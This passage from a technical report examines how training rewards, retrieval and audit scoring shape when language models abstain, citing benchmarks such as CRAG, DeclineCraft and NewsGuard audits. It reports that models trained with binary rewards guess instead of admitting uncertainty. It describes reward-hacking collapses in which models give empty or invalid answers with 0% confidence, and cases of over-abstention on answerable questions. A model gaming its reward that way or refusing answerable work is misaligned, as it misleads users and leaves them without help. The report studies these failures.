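When a right answer earns 1 and any other reply earns 0, declining earns less than the average for its group of replies whenever the group contains a right answer, so training makes it less likely. If the group contains no right answer, every reply earns 0 and the group has no effect. Training therefore never makes "I don't know" more likely, and abstention disappears over time.

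With an error penalty L, a group with r right and w wrong answers has a total reward of r − Lw. Declining earns 0, which is above average if r < Lw, or

r / (r + w) < L / (1 + L).

This is Chow's rule, with p replaced by the share of sampled answers that are right. Repeated sampling estimates the model's chances on the training questions, so the model doesn't need to. On new questions, the model has to generalize from what it learned.

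The signal also requires some replies in the group to decline and others to answer. A model that never declines during training never receives a reward for declining, however large the penalty.

### Three-valued rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than SimpleQA, trained models with the rewards in the right half of the table: 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The models were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and another language model marked the answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with coverage and selective risk calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

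| Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 92% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 100% | 49% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples | 48.4% | 33.1% | 82% | 41% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 100% | 40% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 76% | 26% |

The model trained with the two-valued reward gave the most right answers and almost never abstained. The model trained with the three-valued reward answered a share of questions 23.8 points lower, but its share of right answers was only 3.7 points lower. Declining at random would have lowered that share by about 14 points. Most of the extra abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers, which is evidence of good selection.

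On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the same model declined to answer 84.5% and got the rest wrong. The model trained with two values answered nearly all the questions in the subset incorrectly.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. Each value implies a different threshold.

| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Right minus wrong |
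|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 32% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 76% | 26% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 66% | 24% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for declining gives the best balance. But they scored the models by right minus wrong answers, which also gives no points for declining. If the test gives half a point for declining, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher than the one trained with a reward of 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. A better interpretation of these results is that a developer can choose the operating point by choosing the reward.

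On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the three-valued reward raised the score for right minus wrong answers from −60.5 to −0.9, a larger gain than on CRAG. But the trained model still scored slightly below a system that always abstains, because it answered 31% of the questions with a selective risk of 51%. It got 15.0% of all questions right, while the two-valued model answered nearly all of them and got 26.1% right. This suggests that the three-valued model over-abstained on about one in six of the questions it declined, and that declining mostly avoided wrong answers.

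Wei and colleagues describe a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained in the same way, as comparable with GPT-5. Averaged over four test sets, the two models' selective risks are similar, at 29% for Llama and 30% for GPT-5. But Llama answered 72% of the questions and GPT-5 answered 93%, so Llama got 51% of all the questions right and GPT-5 got 65%.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples

A developer can also show the model examples of when to decline. Wei and colleagues built their own version of an earlier method called R-Tuning. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then trained the model to reproduce the resulting set of answers.

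This sets a very low threshold. If only one of 256 replies is right, the label is still the reference answer, so the model learns to give some answers that it almost never produces on its own.

When Llama had to answer CRAG questions from memory, this training reduced its coverage from 85% to 65% but raised its selective risk from 53% to 60%. The model declined more often but chose poorly which questions to decline. In the same test, the three-valued reward produced 55% coverage and 30% selective risk.

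R-Tuning also failed on mathematics, which was absent from the training data. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the untrained model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, a selective risk of 73% at 9% coverage. Fine-tuning on the CRAG reference answers alone cut the share of right answers to 16.3%, so learning when to decline was not the only cause of the drop. The model trained with the three-valued reward answered 97% of the problems with a risk of 13%.

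Part of the problem may be that the examples are fixed in advance, while the model's abilities change during training. A related method trains the model to prefer one reply in a pair, such as "I don't know" over a wrong answer. When the pairs were built only once, selective risk on CRAG was 46% at 94% coverage. Rebuilding the pairs from new replies cut the risk to 34% by the third round, but the risk rose to 39% in the fourth. GRPO samples new replies throughout training, so its training signal reflects the model's current abilities more closely.

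### Rewarding an honest probability

A model trained with a single penalty learns to decline at a single threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained models to state a confidence q with every answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

c − (q − c)².

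This reward is exactly twice the average score derived above for the Brier score, taken over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training with it therefore prepares a model for an operator whose threshold is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward favours both giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting confidence honestly.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies paragraphs with each question. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers first removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer. They tested the model on the original HotpotQA and six other datasets, including SimpleQA and GSM8K.

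| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

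RLCR models always give an answer, so without a threshold their coverage on HotpotQA is 100% and their selective risk is 38%. The training improved ranking as well as calibration, raising AUROC from chance to 0.69. On HotpotQA, however, token probabilities ranked the answers slightly better, despite being badly calibrated. RLCR's clearest advantage was on the other datasets, but its calibration error there was 0.21, which is still too large for an operator to set a threshold from the stated probability alone.

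Damani and colleagues also trained a model with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong one. When they told it to always answer, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.61 on HotpotQA. They suggest that this reward only teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below a single threshold. They did not publish how often the model declined when it was free to, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it chose when to decline.

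### Rewarding the ranking itself

Luo and colleagues argue that training should target the ranking directly. Their method, RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), pools 32 replies to each of 48 questions and sorts all 1,536 by stated confidence. It then gives each reply the weight that an error at that rank would have in AURC. The reward is this weight, positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. In the running example of ten answers, the most confident answer would gain or lose 2.93 points and the least confident 0.10.

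AURC only counts errors, so using it directly as a reward would give nothing for right answers. Luo and colleagues added the positive half so that right answers would also provide a signal. The resulting reward does not favor honest probabilities, because a reply that is more likely right than wrong gains, on average, from a higher stated confidence, whether its true chance of being right is 60% or 90%.

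Researchers trained the same Qwen model on HotpotQA with different rewards. They then compared selective risk at fixed coverage on test questions from the original and modified versions of the dataset.

| Training | Risk at 10% coverage | Risk at 25% | Risk at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 54.5% | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| RLCR | 46.5% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
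| RLSR | 34.0% | 36.8% | 42.8% |

Every model declines the same share of questions in each column, so these differences can't come from some models declining more often. Luo and colleagues also report that the three trained models have similar accuracy when they answer every question, so RLSR's advantage comes mostly from better ranking. But RLSR's calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for RLCR.

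The gain was smaller on the six other datasets. At 10% coverage, RLSR had a risk of 38.0%, compared with 40.9% for the untrained model. The gain also depended on ranking many questions together. The AURC on these datasets was 0.41 with 48 questions in each batch, but 0.47 with 32, which was no better than RLCR's 0.46 or the untrained model's 0.44. Most of this decline in performance was on mathematics.

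Damani and colleagues found that, on new kinds of question, RLCR ranked answers much better than the untrained model did, while Luo and colleagues found a slightly worse AURC. Both used Qwen2.5-7B and largely the same datasets, but each group ran the other methods itself. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison to resolve the disagreement.

### Training with the threshold in the prompt

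A single model could serve users with different stakes if it learned to follow a stated threshold. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B could learn to do this. Each training prompt stated a threshold t of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90, and the reward was c − t for an answer and 0 for declining. They then tested the model on TriviaQA questions at two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85.

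They also trained a separate copy of the model as a selector, using 8,000 candidate answers marked right or wrong. The selector estimated the chance that an answer was right, and software withheld the answer if the estimate was t or lower. This table gives the results on 200 TriviaQA questions, averaged over three training runs for each method.

| Threshold | Coverage, threshold in prompt | Risk, threshold in prompt | Coverage, selector | Risk, selector |
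|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 29.8% | 26.8% | 45.7% | 16.1% |
| 0.75 | 30.3% | 27.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.90 | 26.5% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The trained model became more cautious overall but barely adjusted to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, about 75% of its answers were right, so it would have scored higher by declining everything. Training on several thresholds did not solve the problem Moon had found in his trials with OLMo 3.

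As a control, Terven and colleagues trained another version with the same prompts but a reward that always used t = 0.75. On the full set of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced this version's coverage by 2.2 points, compared with 2.0 points for the model whose reward matched the prompt. The matching reward therefore can't explain the small response to the stated threshold.

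One possible reason is that the signal often vanishes. If all eight sampled replies to a question are answers, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the change. Terven and colleagues do not claim this caused their result. They trained on only 504 questions, and results varied widely between runs, so a longer or different training procedure might work better.

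Penalizing errors at all had a clearer effect. An earlier experiment with Qwen3-14B compared a reward that used the stated threshold with one that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. At thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80, the model trained with the first reward scored 0.167 points more per TriviaQA question.

The selector's gain came from better ranking. At t = 0.65, it released about 41% of the answers to the 2,000 questions, with a risk of 16.2%. A simpler filter, which used the original model's P(True) recalibrated on known answers, released 40% of the same set with a risk of 23.0%. Giving the simpler filter the selector's 8,000 training labels made no difference, because recalibration left the order of its scores unchanged. The selector was also quick to train, with its three runs taking 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

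The advantage did not carry over fully to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The results below for each method are averaged over both test thresholds.

| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Risk, TriviaQA | Coverage, NQ-Open | Risk, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained model, threshold in prompt | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
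| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On NQ-Open, every method scored below the always-abstain baseline. The selector still ranked answers better than P(True) did (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.65), but its probabilities were too high for the new questions. Automatic grading made the results look worse than they were because it accepted only answers that matched a reference. After a person reviewed some of the replies, the selector's average score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or harmed.

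### Collapse to always abstaining

Training can teach a model to decline nearly every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the training answers with a simple rule-based check, Llama answered only about 4% of the CRAG questions and got all of those wrong.

A checker that fails to recognize some right answers raises the effective threshold, just as wrong reference answers do. If it rejects half of the right answers, a penalty of 1 implies a threshold of 1 instead of 0.5, and even a model that is always right gains nothing by answering. A collapse into always declining is also hard to reverse, because once every sampled reply declines, all the rewards are equal and nothing makes answering more likely again.

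Models that must state a probability can collapse in another way. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued its training with the Brier loss as the only reward. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. When they applied the reward only to the part of the reply that assessed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%, but AUROC was just 0.53.

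Adding a point for a right answer removes the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence under the Brier loss, but not always under the logarithmic score. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. Honest answers have a higher expected reward only when their chance of being right is above 65%.

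Damani and colleagues showed this with a task in which the model had to predict the next of five possible outcomes from at most five earlier draws. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier loss got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, where the model could find a good answer more often, training with the logarithmic score did not lead it to default to invalid answers, and it reached 59.5% accuracy.

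### What developers have disclosed

All of these experiments used open models, and none shows how a company trained a commercial one. *TruthRL* comes closest, since most of its authors work at Meta. They published the reward, results and code, but didn't say whether Meta has used the method in any model it released.

The order of preference in OpenAI's guidelines matches that of a three-valued reward, but the guidelines don't specify the rewards OpenAI used in training. A model's behaviour isn't enough to identify them either. For example, GPT-6 Astra's very high rate of declining on FinCutBench could result from a large penalty for errors, training on "I don't know" examples, or a checker that rejected too many right answers.

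## Non-answers in systems that search the web

Most of the tests so far had models answer from memory. An answer engine can also search for documents and answer from those, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the first documents do not settle the question, it can search again, and it can decline to answer at any step.

Chow's rule extends to the decision to search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong answer loses 3 points and that the candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right. Answering at once earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so declining is better. Now suppose a search has an even chance of finding a document that raises the probability to 95%, and otherwise finds nothing, which lowers it to 25%. If the system answers in the first case and declines in the second, it earns

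½ × (0.95 − 0.05 × 3) + ½ × 0 = 0.40

points on average, minus the cost of searching. If it answers in both cases, it earns

½ × (0.95 − 0.05 × 3) + ½ × (0.25 − 0.75 × 3) = −0.60,

which is what it would have earned without searching. A real search can also replace a wrong candidate answer with a right one, which this example leaves out. But some of the value of a search comes from declining when the search fails.

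### Whether the documents contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieved text sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A text that names CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains why web pages go missing is insufficient, even though it is closely related to the question.

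Applying this label doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a live system can use it. To automate the labelling, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the known answer appeared in the text matched the human labels in 81%, and that method requires having the answer already.

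The retrieved text was insufficient for 52 of the 115 questions. The table shows how five models from 2024 replied to those 52. The column for wrong answers as a share of answers given is calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong among answers given | Wrong when the text was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 81% | 14.3% |
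| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 40% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 79% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 71% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 78% | 25.4% |

Every model declined to answer at least half of these questions, but when they did answer, all except GPT-4o were usually wrong. One question is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The models also made mistakes when the text supported an answer (last column), so better searching would not remove all the errors.

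Joren and colleagues also report that adding documents made models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. Much of the fall was desirable, because 77.4% of the texts retrieved for these questions contained enough information to answer them.

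More worryingly, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no documents and 66.1% when the documents were insufficient. However, the first percentage covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search failed, and those may be harder.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

The simplest policy, declining whenever the text is insufficient, would withhold many correct answers. On three larger sets of questions, leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient text. Sometimes the model had learned the missing fact in training. In other cases, the text clarified an ambiguous question, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed correctly.

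Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. Their method, selective generation, has four steps:

1. The model answers and estimates the probability that its answer is right. For open models, this is P(True), averaged over repeated checks of 20 sampled answers.
2. A smaller model labels the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, uses both signals to predict whether the answer is wrong.
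4. The system withholds the answer if the resulting score is below a threshold that the operator sets.

Among the questions a model answered, the method raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain was over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at low coverage, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same questions near 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got few questions right, the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight, and there was no gain. The label is most useful when a model does well with good documents and its confidence does not already indicate when the documents are poor.

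Training on "I don't know" examples worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to 400 whose accompanying text was insufficient. The model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on the original answers alone eliminated abstention, so the 400 examples only partly offset the effect of training on the other 1,600.

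### CRAG's scoring and results

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *CRAG*, introduced the benchmark that *TruthRL* later used for training. It has 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general subjects. Each comes with up to 50 saved web pages, and systems can also query a simulated database. Human graders use four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Right, with nothing invented | 1 |
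| Acceptable | Useful, with minor errors | 0.5 |
| Missing | "I don't know", a request for clarification, or an empty reply | 0 |
| Incorrect | Wrong or irrelevant | −1 |

The average is the "truthfulness" score. Automatic grading merges the top two grades and gives both 1 point, which implies a threshold of 0.5. A system crash and a well-judged abstention both count as missing, so a high missing rate does not always indicate caution.

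Yang and colleagues estimate that the first five web pages contain the answer to about 69% of the questions, and that all 50 pages contain it for 85%. The remaining questions test whether a system declines to answer when its search has failed. The table shows results for two models on 1,335 questions, with selective risk calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Sources | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk | Truthfulness |
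|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Memory only | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 29% | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Up to 5 pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 44% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Up to 50 pages and database | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 41% | 13.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Memory only | 32.3% | 28.9% | 38.8% | 47% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Up to 5 pages | 35.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 47% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Up to 50 pages and database | 40.6% | 31.6% | 27.8% | 44% | 9.1 |

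With up to five pages, GPT-4 Turbo's share of right answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 14.7. Even with the full set of sources, searching would have improved its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about 0.6 points. Llama, which had guessed more often from memory, improved with searching on every measure except its share of wrong answers. So the effect of search on reliability depends partly on how cautious the model was beforehand.

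These were basic systems that put as much retrieved text into the prompt as would fit. *KERAG* (2025) reports results for more elaborate ones on the same benchmark. Its system got 73.2% of the questions right and 20.2% wrong, for a truthfulness score of 52.9. GPT-4o with tools got 36.2% right and 4.7% wrong, for a score of 31.5, and declined most of the rest. KERAG's system is clearly better when a wrong answer loses 1 point. But GPT-4o would score higher if a wrong answer lost more than about 2.4 points, and its score at 2.4 would still be above zero.

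### Two benchmarks with opposite results

More recent tests disagree on whether a search makes models more or less willing to decline.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark built from a fan-written encyclopedia of the video game *Minecraft*. The models could search only pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The benchmark has 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about features documented later. One of the 300 asks how much protection copper horse armor gives. The available pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

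A reply counts as a correct abstention only if the model admits that it lacks the information. One model replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and therefore gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this "premise denial" and count it as a failure, because an item missing from old pages may exist now. The table gives averages over 27 models, 13 of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning.

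| Condition | Correct abstention | Premise denial | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 32.4% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | 69.3% |

The rate of correct abstention more than tripled with one search. Part of the increase comes from not counting premise denials as abstentions, but if they were counted, the rate would still rise from about 50% to 70%.

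*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found the opposite with nine models. It reports that searching raised accuracy by 24.0% and lowered abstention by 12.8%, but these are relative changes. In the individual models' scores, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while average abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of the fall in abstention. The average for the other eight fell by only 2.5 points.

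Differences in the kind of question probably explain much of the disagreement. In DeclineCraft, each unanswerable question has an answer, but the documents don't contain it, and pages about similar items can make its absence obvious. The over-searching test uses defective questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, or what the capital of Georgia is without specifying the country or the US state. Searching for such a question can return text that seems to answer it.

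The retrieved evidence in the over-searching test fits this explanation. When all the relevant documents suggested that a question had no answer, the six models examined abstained about 89% to 99% of the time. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the models abstained 16% to 20% of the time. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents suggested that there was no answer, since people write much more about what they know than about what nobody knows. The documents may not have caused the difference in abstention, because some questions may be both easier to recognise as unanswerable and more likely to retrieve such documents. When the researchers added ten artificial documents suggesting no answer for each question, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, though many of these documents may have ranked too low to be retrieved.

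### The cost of searching again

In both benchmarks, repeated searches can reduce abstention with little gain in accuracy. In DeclineCraft, allowing up to two more rounds reduced correct abstention by 10 points on average and raised accuracy by less than one. The over-searching test varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, while abstention kept falling.

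In one case that Thakur and colleagues describe, GPT-OSS 120B searched once and correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. More searching gives a model more chances to find both the answer and text that only looks like it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra searches from that of the extra text. Showing the models ten passages instead of five after a single search also reduced correct abstention on average.

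Companies nevertheless have good reasons to offer repeated searches. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of someone who asks for the specifications of a server used in a project. The first search may find only the server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. A system that stopped there would decline a question it could have answered. A single search found the relevant passage for 91% of DeclineCraft's answerable questions, so DeclineCraft has few questions of this type and probably understates the benefit of searching again.

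### Current scores with search

DeclineCraft's results after one search show how differently recent models behave with the same documents.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extended reasoning | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no extended reasoning | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
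| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no extended reasoning | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest abstention score but also declined about a fifth of the questions answerable from the documents. Gemma 4 31B got nearly the same score with much less over-abstention, although it had helped to check the benchmark's questions and grade the answers. Larger models were more accurate, but neither size nor release date had a statistically significant link with correct abstention. The test did not include the large commercial models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which often decline elsewhere and so might score very differently.

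Thakur and colleagues also tested three small models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. All three models abstained more often after fine-tuning but were not much better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

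Instructions can have a similar effect. In the over-searching test, telling six models that they could abstain raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4% to 69.9%. Including examples of good abstentions in the prompt raised abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. A stricter instruction can make models decline too often. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models on documents with gaps and defects, has a prompt that restricts them to the supplied text. When Thakur and colleagues used this prompt on DeclineCraft, models declined many answerable questions.

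### Documents with false answers

A document can also supply a plausible but false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests this by replacing the right answer in a passage with a wrong one. It counts only abstention as correct and finds that prompting small models to abstain does not work in this situation.

A sufficiency check would not solve the problem, because a text containing a plausible but false answer is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. The system would need evidence that the source is unreliable, such as a conflict with other documents or with what the model has memorised. Answer engines that search the open web face this problem constantly, and one series of audits focuses on it.

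### NewsGuard's monthly audits

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests leading chatbots and answer engines each month with prompts about false claims in the news. It sorts the replies into those that refute the claim, those that repeat it and those that do neither, which it calls non-responses. Its "fail rate" includes both the replies that repeat the claim and the non-responses.

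NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure because a product that avoids a topic has not given the user accurate information about it. The category includes both refusals to discuss sensitive subjects and replies that cite the model's training cutoff, so it mixes policy refusals with abstention.

In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025) published an anniversary edition that compared August 2025 with August 2024. The table also includes NewsGuard's June 2025 audit (NewsGuard, 2025) and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The refutation rates for the two Augusts and all the selective risk figures are calculated from the published rates.

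| Audit | Refuted the claim | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Fail rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 18% | 31% | 49% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 40% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

By NewsGuard's own definition, the average fail rate fell from 49% to 35%. The rate of false claims nearly doubled, as the anniversary announcement explains in its body, but the subtitle says that the average fail rate doubled.

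Both changes happened because the products stopped declining to answer. Over the year, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, refutations rose by 14 and false claims rose by 17. If the other replies stayed about the same, roughly 45% of the questions that the products used to decline now got a right answer. By Chow's rule, this was an improvement only if repeating a false claim loses less than about 0.8 points.

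NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the shift to real-time web search. The products could now find material on recent events, but they also found false stories, some of which propagandists had planted for them to find. This explanation is plausible and fits the problem with misleading documents. But the audits did not compare the same product with and without search, and companies may have changed other things during the year.

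The monthly results also vary too much for a comparison of two Augusts to establish a trend. Between July and August 2025, the rate of false claims rose from 20% to 35%, while non-responses fell by only 5 points. Even if the products gave false answers to all the questions they had stopped declining, this would explain only a third of the increase. The claims change each month, and some are probably harder to refute than others. The number of products also fell from 11 to 10.

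### Failure, neutral or success

CRAG's test of five commercial products shows how the scoring of non-answers can change their ranking. In 2024, Yang and colleagues asked each product the 1,335 questions and had people grade the replies. In the table, "right" includes acceptable answers, and the ranks are in brackets. All the columns except the rate of non-answers and the CRAG score are calculated from their results.

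| Product | No answer | Failure: share right | Neutral: CRAG score | Left out: share right among answers | Success: share not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 7.8% | 74.3% (1) | 50.6 (1) | 80.6% (2) | 82.1% (3) |
| Gemini Advanced | 12.5% | 70.9% (3) | 49.3 (2) | 81.0% (1) | 83.4% (2) |
| ChatGPT Plus | 1.9% | 73.1% (2) | 41.5 (3) | 74.5% (4) | 75.0% (4) |
| Meta SG | 21.8% | 62.2% (5) | 41.4 (4) | 79.5% (3) | 84.0% (1) |
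| Perplexity | 10.1% | 64.6% (4) | 34.9 (5) | 71.9% (5) | 74.7% (5) |

Meta SG, a system from the company that led the development of CRAG, ranks last if non-answers count as failures and first if they count as successes. Its lead in the last column is only 0.6 percentage points, or about eight questions, but it differs greatly from ChatGPT Plus, which got 10.9 points more of the questions right and 9.0 points more wrong.

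Counting non-answers as successes is hard to defend as a general rule, because a product that never answered would score 100%. Counting them as failures rewards guessing, as binary grading does. Leaving them out gives one minus selective risk, which favours a product that answers only a few easy questions. A penalty for wrong answers avoids these extremes, but someone has to choose its size. With a penalty above 2, Gemini Advanced would overtake Copilot Pro. Meta SG would take first place only with a penalty above about 14, and all five products would then score far below a system that always abstains.

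The mix of question types also affects how the systems rank. When Yang and colleagues weighted the types by how often real users ask them, Meta SG's score rose to 50.5, while ChatGPT Plus stayed at 41.8 and fell to last place.

The direction of the trend in NewsGuard's results also depends on how non-responses are counted. Between the two Augusts, the average product's score rose from 51% to 65% if non-responses count as failures, but fell from 82% to 65% if they count as successes. If each wrong answer loses a point and non-responses score zero, the score barely changed, from 33 to 30 points per 100 prompts.

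The scoring of non-answers hardly matters when products almost never decline to answer. This seems to be the case in a *BMJ Open* study that asked five chatbots 50 questions about subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. According to LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*, the researchers rated half of the replies as problematic and found that refusals were rare. They also say that chatbots do not access real-time data by default, so the study is weaker evidence about products that search. The 50% is also an unreliable estimate of selective risk, because "problematic" is a broader category than "wrong".

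### What an audit cannot show

An audit gives only one point on a product's risk-coverage curve, without the confidence scores behind the replies. A fall in non-responses therefore does not establish that the company lowered its confidence threshold. Better search results or different questions could also lead the system to answer more often at the same threshold.

An audit also can't determine how many errors products would have avoided by declining more often, because that depends on which prompts they would have declined. In August 2025, the products in NewsGuard's audit repeated false claims in 35% of their replies and never declined. Suppose they had declined 31% of the prompts, as they did a year earlier. The rate of false claims would have fallen to about 24% if they had chosen those prompts at random, and to 4% if they had declined only prompts they would otherwise have answered with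 false claims. It would have stayed at 35% if they had declined only prompts they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Real systems may not come close to perfect selection on these prompts. When several websites repeat the same false story, the retrieved documents agree, so a confidence score based on that agreement would be high.

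## How product pressure sets the threshold

The company that runs an answer engine decides how readily the engine declines to answer, but the company gains and loses different things from a reply than the user does. Their thresholds under Chow's rule therefore differ.

### One answer, two thresholds

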